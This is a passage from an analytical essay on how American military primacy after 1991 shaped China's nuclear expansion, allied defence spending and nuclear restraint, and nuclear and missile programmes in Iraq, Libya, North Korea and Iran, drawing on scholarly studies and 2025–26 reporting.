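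Hui Zhang attributes China's nuclear expansion to a change of enemy. China designed its force of the 1980s to strike Soviet cities. Once its leaders thought it could do that, they stopped building warheads and producing material for them. The force could hardly have retaliated against the United States, but this mattered little while the two countries were almost allies. After 2011, Chinese leaders began to regard the United States as their principal opponent, and they set the size of the new force during military reforms in 2015–16. In Zhang's account, they mainly feared that American weapons could destroy most Chinese missiles on the ground and that missile defences could stop the rest.

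This is evidence that American superiority provoked China's build-up, but it also shows that superiority was not enough by itself to cause one. The United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons throughout the 1990s and 2000s, and China did little about it until it expected a serious conflict. Lieber and Press were right in 2006 to expect a larger Chinese arsenal, but China began building the silo fields only in 2020.

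Tong Zhao, another specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, emphasises status and political pressure. Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted* reports his argument that Chinese leaders believed their apparent weakness encouraged American assertiveness, and that they wanted to undermine America's confidence in its dominance. On this account, American primacy is again the cause of the build-up, but making China's arsenal safer from attack would not be enough to satisfy its leaders.

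The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If China wants to be sure it can retaliate, it can stop once enough warheads would survive an attack, although American missile defences such as Golden Dome would raise the number it needs. If it wants to change how Washington sees the balance of power, it has no obvious stopping point. The arsenal's slower growth in 2025 fits Zhang's account a little better, but problems in China's military may be a simpler explanation. American intelligence reported in 2024 that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not work properly, and Xi Jinping has removed many senior officers.

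In a third explanation, Cunningham attributes the faster expansion mainly to changes in who influences nuclear strategy inside China. She has found little evidence that China now plans to use nuclear weapons first. If she is right, American actions may have given supporters of a larger arsenal a good argument without deciding the outcome.

Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that China's present expansion will produce nuclear parity with the United States, though some American officials think China wants it. Even the Pentagon's highest projection, 1,500 warheads by 2035, is less than half the current American stockpile, and the Pentagon has left that projection out of its last three annual reports. The United States has not enlarged its own stockpile in response, so the Chinese expansion is still a build-up rather than a nuclear arms race.

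### Delay, redirection or cause

The best-supported conclusion is that American primacy changed which weapons China built. Chinese leaders ruled out quickly matching the conventional forces of the much stronger United States, and chose weapons that would make it dangerous for the United States to intervene. If the United States had been unable to send carriers to defend Taiwan, China would still have wanted missiles that could hit the island, but it would have had far less use for a ballistic missile that hits ships or for weapons that destroy satellites.

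American primacy probably also delayed direct competition, but it is hard to say by how much. Cunningham describes China's substitute weapons as a successful stopgap while its conventional forces improved. Cheung reports that after the 2008 financial crisis, Chinese leaders thought American dominance might be slipping and became more assertive. This fits the argument that a large lead discourages rivals from competing until it shrinks. But China was also much richer by then, and the PLA of the 1990s could not have competed directly with the United States even if its leaders had been confident of success.

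The case that American superiority caused the whole competition is weaker. The dispute over Taiwan predates it, economic growth paid for the build-up, and China's army and defence industry wanted more weapons for their own reasons. American superiority turned these pressures into a contest with the United States because American forces stood in the way of what China wanted. China is now entering fields it once avoided. In 2025 it tested two prototypes of a new generation of combat aircraft, and it aims to finish modernising all its forces by 2035.

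## How American protection affected its allies' arming

Germany, Japan and South Korea could have armed much more heavily than they did after 1991. Each hosted American troops and had a treaty that committed the United States to its defence. This protection probably kept their military spending down, and it helped stop some allies from building nuclear weapons. It was already doing both during the Cold War, so neither effect depends on the United States being the only great power.

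### How a guarantee replaces an ally's own forces

Economists treat defence as a good that allies share, because forces that deter an attack on one member also protect the others. *Asia-Pacific Demand for Military Expenditure* (2018) sets out the standard model, in which a government divides national income between civilian goods and defence. The government cares about its own and its allies' defence combined, so the defence its allies provide works like extra income.

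Countries free-ride when they let others pay for security that everyone enjoys. Suppose a country has an income of 1,000 and wants to devote 2 percent of its resources to defence. Without allies, it spends 20. If its allies provide defence worth 10, its resources are in effect 1,010 and it wants defence worth 20.2, so it spends only 10.2 itself. Its own spending falls by 9.8, almost as much as its allies contribute.

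Real governments have reasons to cut less. An ally may stay out of a war or take time to mobilise, as DiGiuseppe and Poast (2016) note in *Arms versus Democratic Allies*, so a country still needs enough forces to hold out alone. Its forces may also do jobs that no ally will do for it.

A security guarantee also gives an ally's neighbours less reason to arm, mainly when they share a protector, as France and Germany do, or Japan and South Korea. Protecting Japan may have prevented an arms race between Japan and South Korea, but it also kept American carriers near China, and China built missiles to sink them.

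### Allied budgets after 1991

By this reasoning, Germany and Japan should have spent a small share of GDP on their militaries, and South Korea a larger one, because it has a land border with an enemy. This is roughly what happened. Germany's military spending fell below 2 percent of GDP after 1990 and averaged 1.2 percent from 2009 to 2016, according to *You don't Pay Your Bills You Get No Protection* (Founta, Kollias and Tzeremes, 2025). Japan had a rule that limited military spending to about 1 percent of GDP. South Korea's military spending fell as a share of GDP after 1991 but was still 2.3 percent in 2016.

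The fall in Germany's military burden is poor evidence that American protection reduced arming, however, because the guarantee was not new. West Germany was one of NATO's highest spenders during the Cold War, when it hosted about 250,000 American troops, according to E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* The end of the Soviet threat explains the fall better, although the guarantee may explain why Germany felt safe spending so much less.

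Taiwan fits the theory badly. It has no defence treaty with the United States, and China claims its territory, yet it spent 1.8 percent of its GDP on its military in 2016, a smaller share than South Korea spent.

Since about 1960 the United States has produced 36 percent of its alliances' combined GDP but paid for more than 61 percent of their military spending, according to the Cato Institute's *Uncle Sucker*. That gap overstates free-riding, because the United States also buys forces for its own purposes. Washington has also sometimes preferred weak allies. Allies that pay more for their own defence save the United States money but can more easily ignore its wishes, according to The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma*.

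### What the statistical studies found

DiGiuseppe and Poast compared military spending in countries with and without defence pacts from 1950 to 2001, allowing for income, wars, rivals' spending and political system. Pacts in general made no detectable difference. But countries that had a pact with a democracy spent about 5 percent less than their previous year's budget would otherwise predict. Because each budget builds on the last, the gap grows to 39 percent after twenty years. DiGiuseppe and Poast think countries trust democracies more to keep their promises.

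The result is weaker evidence about American protection than it seems. A pact with the United States had no clear effect beyond the effect of a pact with any democracy. When DiGiuseppe and Poast measured NATO membership separately, it was associated with about 7 percent higher military spending, enough to cancel the saving from having a democratic ally. Most of their data also come from the Cold War.

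DiGiuseppe and Shea (2021), in *Alliances, signals of support, and military effort*, built an index of American support for other countries from 1960 to 2010, using signals such as troop deployments, joint exercises, arms transfers and leaders' visits. An American defence pact alone had a negligible effect on the share of GDP a country spent on its military. Where support was very strong, countries with a pact spent about 0.9 percent of GDP less than countries without one. The rivals of well-supported allies also spent a smaller share, which would fit the theory's prediction that neighbours benefit.

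But these comparisons are between allies and non-allies that received equally strong support. The published coefficients imply that allies with more support spent slightly more than allies with less, and that their rivals did too. Washington probably gives the most reassurance to the allies in the most danger, so we can't conclude from the study that sending more troops to an ally would lower its military budget.

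More broadly, countries do not acquire allies at random. A threatened country may both seek an ally and buy more weapons, which hides any saving from the alliance. A country that is unwilling to spend may look for a protector, which makes the saving look larger than it is. DiGiuseppe and Poast tried to account for this by jointly estimating equations for military spending, the chance of having a democratic ally and the chance of having a non-democratic ally. Having a democratic ally was still associated with lower spending. Low spenders were also more likely to have democratic allies, so the influence probably runs both ways.

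The method assumes that last year's alliances affect this year's spending only through this year's alliances. This assumption is doubtful if a country has spent decades designing its army around American help.

Other researchers measure free-riding by testing whether a country cuts its defense budget when its allies raise theirs. *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending* (Kuokštytė and Kuokštis, 2024) examines 27 NATO members between 1975 and 2021. It estimates that if all the other members permanently raised spending by 1 percent, a typical member would cut its own by about 0.02 percent at first and by 0.2 to 0.3 percent over 15 years. In the imaginary country above, the same change would cause a cut of almost 1 percent at once. The finding held when Kuokštytė and Kuokštis left out the United States and when they allowed for Russian spending. NATO members free-ride,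 but much less than the simple theory predicts. The method can't measure the effect of the American guarantee, because the guarantee hardly changed in most of those years.

The evidence from Asia is harder to interpret. *Asia-Pacific Demand for Military Expenditure* covers 19 countries from 1991 to 2015. Six current or former American allies accounted for 60 percent of the group's military spending in 1991 but only 25 percent in 2015, while China's share rose from 17 to 41 percent. As a group, the allies spent less as China spent more. The article concludes that they did not see China as a threat, but they may have seen it as a threat and trusted the United States to deal with it. Countries without an American alliance raised their spending along with China's after 2002, which fits the second explanation. However, much of that increase came from Russia, which had other reasons to arm.

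Japan and South Korea responded differently. Japan spent less on its military when the United States and its other Asian allies spent more, as the theory predicts, and more when China did. South Korea spent more when the United States and the other allies did, and showed no clear reaction to China. For the region as a whole, such effects also became statistically undetectable once the analysis included each country's spending in the previous year. The sample excludes Taiwan and North Korea because they lack comparable data.

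Some defence agreements may even raise spending. In Kinne and Kang's computer model, described in *Free Riding, Network Effects, and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks*, two-country agreements raise spending by committing both partners to joint activities, while dense networks of agreements lower it.

### Allies that stayed without nuclear weapons

American protection probably affected its allies' pursuit of nuclear weapons more than their military budgets. West Germany pursued a bomb between 1954 and 1969. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy, 2015) argues from this case that a promise of protection may not be enough to stop an ally from seeking nuclear weapons, and that the protector may also have to threaten to abandon the ally.

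West Germans argued bitterly over whether to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so renounce nuclear weapons. Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister, led the opponents. Willy Brandt supported it and signed in November 1969, soon after an election made him chancellor. According to Payne (2026), West Germany attached conditions, including that the American nuclear guarantee continue. This evidence is unusually direct because the government itself named American protection as a reason for its restraint.

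American guarantees did not always prevent allies from building nuclear weapons. Britain and France built them while allied with the United States. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) compares West Germany, Japan and South Korea in detail, and Taiwan and four other countries more briefly. Lanoszka found that alliances do less to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons than many people assume. He also found that keeping an ally from starting a nuclear programme was easier than ending one, and that an ally's economic or technological dependence did more to end a programme than other kinds of pressure.

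Van Hooft notes in a roundtable on the book that its three main cases run from 1952 to 1980. The United States therefore restrained these allies while it still had a Soviet rival, so primacy did not create the restraint, though it may have helped it last.

Lanoszka argues in *Do Allies Really Free Ride* that European governments agreed during the Cold War to give up nuclear weapons in return for American protection. If so, the low European defense budgets that look like free-riding are partly something Washington accepted as its side of that bargain.

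### Rearmament as a test

If protection kept allied budgets low, allies should arm more when they begin to doubt it. Donald Trump's first term offers an early test, because he threatened that the United States would "go it alone" unless NATO allies spent more. Founta and colleagues compared 2009–2016 with 2017–2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. NATO members' average military spending rose only from 1.5 to 1.6 percent of GDP. Equipment's share of military budgets rose more, from 14 to 22 percent. Founta and colleagues see at most a mild Trump effect, and even that is uncertain because NATO had already set targets for both measures in 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea.

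South Korea reacted faster. In June 2018, Trump announced that the United States would end joint exercises with the country. DiGiuseppe and Shea report that South Korea then announced plans for an aircraft carrier and a 10 percent increase in military spending, citing an uncertain security environment.

The rearmament since 2022 is much larger. Spending in central and western Europe rose 16 percent in 2025, and European NATO members increased their spending faster than in any year since 1953, according to SIPRI. The table gives SIPRI's figures for ten countries, with changes in spending adjusted for inflation.

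| Country | Burden in 2016 (% of GDP) | Burden in 2025 (% of GDP) | Change in spending, 2016–25 | Change in spending, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.1 | 2.3 | +118% | +24% |
| Poland | 1.9 | 4.5 | +207% | +23% |
| Norway | 1.6 | 3.3 | +166% | +49% |
| Sweden | 1.1 | 2.5 | +159% | +24% |
| Spain | 1.1 | 2.1 | +122% | +50% |
| Britain | 2.0 | 2.4 | +32% | −2.0% |
| France | 1.9 | 2.0 | +21% | +1.5% |
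| Japan | 0.9 | 1.4 | +61% | +9.7% |
| South Korea | 2.3 | 2.6 | +30% | +2.6% |
| Taiwan | 1.8 | 2.1 | +59% | +14% |

Germany's military spending passed 2 percent of GDP for the first time since 1990, and Japan's is at its highest share of GDP since 1958. The timing suggests that Russia and China prompted this rearmament and that doubts about American protection added to it. German spending was already growing by more than 10 percent a year in 2023 and 2024, when Joe Biden was president and the United States was financing Ukraine's defence. Japan began its build-up in 2022 because it was worried about China and North Korea.

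Military spending grew by almost the same percentage in Sweden and Norway over the decade. Norway has been in NATO since 1949, but Sweden joined only in 2024, so for most of that time it had no formal American guarantee to lose. Fear of Russia is the obvious common cause, though Sweden may also have counted informally on American help, and it had to prepare for NATO membership.

American influence is easier to see in 2025. Trump called in January for NATO members to spend 5 percent of GDP on defense, and in June they adopted that target for 2035, with at least 3.5 percent for core military spending. Germany exempted most military spending from its constitutional limit on borrowing. The Atlantic Council's *What Explains the Transatlantic Rift?* (2025) reports that some European governments raised their spending pledges because they doubted the American commitment. Spain is far from Russia,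 so its 50 percent increase in military spending was probably due more to alliance pressure than to fear of invasion. Taiwan set a goal of 5 percent by 2030 after Trump called for 10, although China was also intensifying its military exercises around the island.

Britain and France, the two European allies with their own nuclear weapons, increased their military spending least. They depend less on the American guarantee, so we would expect this if doubts about the guarantee were driving the other allies' increases. But it may also be because both already spent a larger share of GDP on defense, and Britain has little room to borrow more.

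The effect of foreign threats on an ally's arming can't be fully separated from the effect of doubt about American protection, because doubt matters most to a country in danger. E-International Relations describes the same pattern in the Cold War, when American warnings of troop withdrawals persuaded West Germany and South Korea, which had hostile armies on their borders, to do more for their own defence. The warnings were much less effective with Japan, which was protected by the sea.

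Even so, the recent increases suggest that American protection did more than the American military lead to keep Germany and Japan from arming. Both countries rearmed as that protection became less certain, although the lead was still large.

### The renewed nuclear question

The same doubts have revived the question of whether allies might seek nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Why Trump's Retreat from US Allies Could Have Nuclear Consequences* warns that an ally might start or restart a weapons programme, or acquire the means to build a bomb quickly. As in the Cold War, regional threats are growing while the United States plans to withdraw troops.

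Luebkemeier (2025) argues that the United States has always given its allies a nuclear commitment rather than a guarantee, because it must put deterring attacks on itself first. The commitment has to be credible to the enemy, acceptable to Americans and reassuring to the ally. In NATO's history, satisfying both Americans and allies has sometimes been harder than convincing the enemy. Luebkemeier still judges that the arrangement has worked for more than 75 years, so allies' doubts do not by themselves mean it is about to fail.

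If *Atomic Assurance* is right that nuclear programmes are easier to prevent than to stop, the United States has most influence before an ally begins one. Withdrawing troops would weaken that influence, because a threat of abandonment means little to an ally that already expects to be abandoned. The United States could still exploit an ally's economic and technological dependence, which Lanoszka found more effective than such threats.

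## Nuclear and missile programmes among weaker states

Governments that opposed the United States after 1991 had no American security guarantee, and several of them wanted nuclear weapons. North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006, is the only country to have built one for the first time since the Soviet Union collapsed. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, but both could already make them by 1991. The United States did much to stop its other opponents from getting nuclear weapons, although its ability to attack them was also one of their reasons for trying. It had less success with missiles and drones, which have spread widely and become far more accurate.

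### Who gave up and who went ahead

| Country | What happened | How much American power mattered |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Dismantled six bombs in 1990–91 | Little |
| Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan | Sent Soviet warheads to Russia by 1996 | A lot, combined with Russian pressure |
| Iraq | Lost its programme after the 1991 war | Decisive |
| Libya | Gave up its programme in 2003 | A lot, though Libya also wanted trade |
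| Syria | Lost a secret reactor to Israeli bombs in 2007 | Little |
| North Korea | Tested a bomb in 2006 | Delayed the bomb, then probably hastened it |
| Iran | Enriched uranium close to weapons grade but has no known bomb | Delayed the programme but supplied a motive |

South Africa's nuclear disarmament should not be credited to American dominance. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and decided within months to end the weapons programme, about two years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, so the threat that had justified the bombs was shrinking. De Klerk also wanted to end the international isolation that apartheid had caused. Some analysts suspect that the white government did not want a black-led successor to inherit the weapons.

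Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory in 1991. Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range warheads, Kazakhstan about 1,400 and Belarus about 80, but Moscow kept control of the launch codes. The United States offered the three states money and recognition to give them up. In 1994 the United States, Russia and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders but did not promise to defend them. American influence mattered, but Russia wanted the warheads back as much as the United States did, so two equal superpowers might have reached the same bargain.

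Six countries acquired nuclear weapons in the 35 years before 1991, and only one has done so in the 35 years since. American primacy explains only part of this slowdown. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had been in force since 1970, and many of the countries best able to build a bomb had been under American protection for decades.

### How denial works

The best way to deny a country nuclear weapons is to control plutonium and highly enriched uranium. A bomb needs one or the other, and making either is the hardest part of building the weapon. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Weapons designers usually want about 90 percent, and reaching that level takes thousands of centrifuges.

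Governments use export controls to stop their companies from selling equipment for weapons programmes. The main nuclear suppliers began coordinating their rules after India's nuclear test of 1974. In 1992 they extended the rules to equipment that also has civilian uses, such as precision machine tools, because Iraq had bought so much of it openly. These controls delay buyers and raise their expenses but do not always stop them. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of companies in several countries.

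Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, then look for what the controls missed by comparing a government's records with the material at its sites. Until the 1990s they mostly visited sites that governments had declared, and Iraq ran a large secret programme alongside its declared one. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places, but only in countries that accept it.

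Sanctions reduce the money and supplies available to a programme. The countries imposing them can also offer relief in return for limits on the programme. That offer gives the target little incentive if it expects the sanctions to continue whatever it does.

Bombing can destroy a plant in a night, but the engineers may survive and rebuild somewhere better hidden. An attacker also has to know where the plant is, and often learns this from inspections. If the target responds by expelling the inspectors, later attacks can become harder.

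After the 1991 war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors destroyed what they found, and sanctions blocked replacements. Monteiro notes that Saddam Hussein abandoned the nuclear programme only grudgingly, when sanctions had made it impossible to get the materials and technology. American primacy helped, because Iraq had just lost a war to the United States and no rival superpower protected it in the Security Council.

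Yet in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to stop weapons programmes that had already ended. Efforts to deny Iraq these weapons had worked, but the Bush administration did not believe they had. Inspectors who find nothing cannot prove that nothing exists, and Saddam had a long record of deceiving them.

The first three steps failed in Syria. North Korea helped the government build a reactor suited to making plutonium, and neither export controls nor inspections revealed it. Israel discovered the reactor and asked the United States to destroy it. George W. Bush declined, and Israeli aircraft bombed it in September 2007. Syria did not rebuild it.

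### Why a state without a patron might want a bomb

Monteiro argues that American primacy drives some weak states towards nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, a state that feared one superpower could seek protection from the other. Under unipolarity, a state that fears the United States has no other superpower to turn to. Countries such as Russia and China can protect themselves, but have little reason to risk a war for someone else and limited means to fight far from home.

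Most weak states accommodate the United States. A few find that too dangerous or think it would mean giving up too much, often because the United States has allied with a neighbour they have fought. If the United States turns against these states, nobody will come to help them, a situation Monteiro calls "extreme self-help". He expects them to strengthen their ordinary defences, look for unconventional ways to fight a stronger army and, if they can, build nuclear weapons that would survive an attack.

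The United States has reasons to stop weaker states from getting nuclear weapons even if it wants only to preserve the existing order. A hostile state with a bomb is much harder to coerce, and its neighbours may want bombs too. The United States therefore demands that the state give up its programme. Agreeing would certainly leave the state vulnerable, whereas refusing gives it some chance of keeping the programme, though it may have to fight and would probably lose. Some governments will refuse, and the United States may then attack before the weapon is ready.

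Other hostile governments see from that war what happened to a state that had no bomb, and they may hurry to build one while American forces are busy. On this theory, using force to stop one state's programme can lead other states to speed up theirs.

Monteiro thinks that American withdrawal from the world would not solve the problem of proliferation. America's enemies would have less reason to seek nuclear weapons, but its former allies and their neighbours would have more. A partial withdrawal could give both groups reason to seek them, because hostile states would still have to prepare for the Americans' return.

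### The count of wars

Monteiro supports his broader claim that unipolarity is not peaceful with figures for wars between states since 1816. He adds up the years each great power existed and calculates the share it spent at war.

| Period | Great-power years | Years at war | Share at war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several great powers, 1816–1945 | 791 | 143 | 18% |
| Two great powers, 1946–1989 | 88 | 14 | 16% |
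| One great power, 1990–2011 | 22 | 13 | 59% |

The probability of a great power entering a new war in any given year was 18.2 percent under unipolarity, compared with 3.4 percent in the Cold War. The unipolar figure is based on only four wars: Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Monteiro himself says that 22 years is too short a period to test this kind of theory.

The method also makes the contrast look larger than it is. The Cold War lasted 44 years in his data, but he counts each year twice, once for each superpower. One or both superpowers were at war in no more than 14 of those 44 years, or 32 percent. That is the fairer figure to compare with 59 percent if the question is how often a great power was at war.

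The war in Afghanistan accounts for most of the remaining gap, covering 11 of the 13 American war years. Without it, the share falls to 45 percent, and without Iraq as well, it falls to 9 percent. Wohlforth (2012) made the same objection in a review of the article, calling the measure "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan.'" He pointed out that by other measures, including the number of wars and a person's chance of dying in organised violence, the years after 1990 were the most peaceful since the modern state system formed in the seventeenth century.

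Both men can be right, because the world as a whole had less war while the leading power fought more. But the figures give little support to the idea that weak states' nuclear programmes lead to war. Only one of Monteiro's four wars, the 2003 invasion of Iraq, was fought to stop weapons programmes. Kosovo was about ethnic violence, and the invasion of Afghanistan was a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Wohlforth added that fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan accounted for well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of America's wars since 1990, and that a theory about relations between states does not explain those long struggles.

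Wohlforth also doubted that lacking a patron matters as much as Monteiro thinks. Reliable protectors are hard to find in any system, and alliances with superpowers made some Cold War conflicts longer and deadlier. He wanted Monteiro to compare similar states in systems with different numbers of great powers. Monteiro's *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) developed the argument at book length and again concluded that keeping its military lead would involve the United States in frequent wars.

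### Testing the theory on Iraq and North Korea

The comparison Wohlforth asked for can be made roughly, because Iraq, Libya and North Korea all sought nuclear weapons or the means to make them before 1991, when they still had ties to the Soviet Union. Losing Soviet patronage therefore cannot explain why their programmes began, though it could explain why some continued or ended in war.

In Iraq, American primacy mainly explains the war, not Saddam's nuclear ambitions. His nuclear programme dates from the 1970s, when his rivals were Iran and Israel and he had a friendship treaty with Moscow. After American-led forces drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, his foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained that none of it would have happened if the Soviets had still been Iraq's patron. In 2003 France, Russia and China opposed an invasion at the UN but did little to prevent it, though Saddam had apparently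 hoped that France or Russia would save him. American primacy left him without a protector when Washington decided to act on its fears about his nuclear ambitions.

North Korea fits the argument about patrons better. Its nuclear research began in the 1960s, and by 1986 it was running a reactor that could produce plutonium. In September 1990 the Soviet foreign minister told North Korean leaders that Moscow would recognise South Korea. They replied that this would leave them with an alliance in name only and force them to provide for themselves the weapons they had relied on the alliance to supply. They may have been bargaining, but their reply closely matches Monteiro's theory.

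North Korea still had a defence treaty with China, and it had thousands of artillery pieces within reach of Seoul, South Korea's capital. When the Clinton administration considered bombing the North's reactor in 1994, it expected a war that could kill enormous numbers of people, so it made a deal instead. North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors less suited to making bombs. The freeze lasted eight years. It was the longest success that denial had in North Korea, and the United States achieved it with incentives as well as threats.

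Monteiro argues that North Korea's behaviour changed in late 2001. In his account, the United States had until then mostly defended the existing order, and North Korea stayed short of a bomb because it feared a preventive attack. After the attacks of 11 September, Washington turned to overthrowing hostile governments, and North Korea moved quickly to get a deterrent. The change was less sharp than this account suggests, because North Korea had already been secretly buying uranium enrichment technology while the plutonium freeze was in force. The Bush administration confronted it over this in late 2002, and the freeze agreement collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003.

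SIPRI estimated that North Korea had about 50 warheads by January 2025. Neither sanctions nor American military superiority had stopped it from building them. Crucially, unlike Iraq, North Korea could do terrible damage to an American ally before it had finished a bomb.

### What governments learned from Iraq and Libya

In April 2003, two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korean officials told American diplomats that their country had nuclear weapons. Monteiro concludes that the invasion led North Korea and Iran, which Bush had grouped with Iraq in an "axis of evil", to speed up their programmes. Waltz likewise concluded that only a nuclear force could deter the United States.

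The dates support a weaker conclusion. North Korea had expelled the inspectors three months before the invasion, so the war could not have caused the expulsion, although fear of being invaded next may have. Iran reacted almost the opposite way. The IAEA and Western governments think it had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted the programme in the autumn of 2003 because of international pressure. Iran kept its enrichment plants, which gave it a way to return to weapons later, and greatly expanded them after 2006. Monteiro is right about the expansion, but Iran seems to have responded to the invasion with caution at first.

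Libya also backed down in December 2003, when its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical programmes and his longer-range missiles. The Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq. However, Libya had been trying since the 1990s to escape sanctions imposed after its agents bombed an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. It opened talks on its weapons in March 2003, just before the invasion, and that October ships working with the United States and Britain intercepted centrifuge parts on their way to Libya. Gaddafi badly wanted sanctions lifted, and the nuclear programme he gave up in return was far from success, with many of its centrifuges still in crates.

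The same show of force led Libya to surrender its programme, Iran to pause the most dangerous part of its own, and North Korea to press on. How close each was to a bomb probably explains much of the difference. A government years away from a weapon faces a long period of danger if it continues. North Korea already had plutonium and could threaten Seoul while it built a weapon.

In March 2011 NATO began bombing Gaddafi's forces to protect civilians in a civil war, and in October rebels killed him. North Korea's foreign ministry said the earlier disarmament deal had been a way to disarm Libya before invading it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for handing over his nuclear equipment. In 2018, after an American official suggested that North Korea should follow the Libyan model, North Korea threatened to cancel a planned summit with Donald Trump.

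Such statements are convenient for governments that want to keep their weapons. North Korea had already tested bombs in 2006 and 2009, so Libya's fate cannot have caused the North Korean programme, though it made disarmament harder to defend. Gaddafi's example was a warning about American promises, but Iran wanted a deal badly enough to accept strict limits only four years after his death.

### Iran from the 2015 deal to the war of 2026

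American power was only one of several causes of Iran's enrichment effort. Iran had fought a devastating war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988, and in 1991 it learned how far Iraq's secret nuclear programme had advanced. Monteiro adds Khamenei's rise to power in 1989 and, above all, the larger American military presence in the Gulf after 1991.

Under a 2015 agreement with six major powers, Iran limited its enrichment to 3.67 percent uranium-235 and its stockpile of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, and accepted close inspection. In return, the other countries lifted many sanctions. Inspectors found that Iran was keeping to the limits, but Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits the following year and began enriching to 60 percent in 2021. Because Iran had accepted a negotiated form of denial and the United States left the agreement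 first, Iran's later enrichment is weak evidence that it would never have accepted denial.

By 13 June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. It had already done the hardest part of enrichment, since most of the effort goes into the early stages. IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Associated Press that the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them.

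Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined in. The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared another plant, at Isfahan, to the IAEA the day before the attack, and inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing began. They still do not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

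The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. They killed Khamenei and other leaders and struck command centres, air defences, missile and drone sites and airfields. Iran fired on Israel, American bases and Gulf states, and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum in June, but fighting resumed in July. Accounts differ on whether the war is over. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) says the June memorandum ended it. A CBS News report republished in Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026) on 3 December still called it a "nine-month war" and described an American naval blockade.

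Because it used force, the United States now knows less about what it most wants to control, Iran's highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on such uranium, but inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's stockpile for almost eighteen months. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) points out that the familiar figure of 440.9 kilograms is an estimate from June 2025, and that the agency cannot establish the current amount or its location. In November 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran probably stores much of the uranium.

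*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran answered that it could not discuss inspections while Trump was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. That may be an excuse, but a full list of sites for inspectors could be used to choose targets, and Iran has asked the IAEA to keep its information confidential.

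Some Iranian politicians now want to go further. Members of parliament are debating a change in nuclear policy and withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). In September one member proposed an urgent bill, arguing that after two rounds of attack the treaty brought Iran nothing but harm. Another replied that senior officials had ruled out withdrawal and said Iran should leave only once it had a weapon, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate. In late November the head of a parliamentary committee said that several bills were ready and awaited a decision by the leadership, the Russian agency RIA Novosti reported. These bills do not by themselves show that Iran will build a bomb, because the threat of withdrawal is also useful in bargaining.

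Monteiro predicted in 2011 that Iran would continue to seek a nuclear capability and that the United States would oppose it, by force if necessary. Both predictions came true, and neither Russia nor China fought for Iran. His account of Iran's motive fits less well. A government convinced that only a bomb could save it should have tried to finish one, yet Iran stayed short of a weapon for more than twenty years after 2003. It may have feared that finishing one would bring an attack. If so, American superiority discouraged Iran from completing a weapon for a long time, but also gave it a reason to stay close to having one.

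The strikes have at least delayed Iran's nuclear programme, because Iran has lost most of its known capacity to enrich uranium. The Pentagon put the cost of the 2026 war at $48.3 billion by November, and *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains* (Ben Ari, 2026) describes a drain on American military stocks and political support. Trump said in November that he would strike again because "long term, it's the only answer", but he cannot know whether another round would be enough while the uranium is missing.

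### Missiles and drones

Controls on missile exports are older than American primacy. In 1987 the United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement with no inspectors or penalties. Under its strictest rules, members promise almost never to export missiles or drones that can carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 kilometres.

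The agreement worked best against countries that needed Western parts and wanted good relations with Washington. Argentina, for example, cancelled a missile it had been developing with Egypt and Iraq. North Korea needed neither. It had obtained Soviet-designed Scud missiles from Egypt, taken them apart and learned to make its own. It then sold missiles or missile technology to Iran, Syria, Libya, Egypt, Pakistan and Yemen, mostly in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

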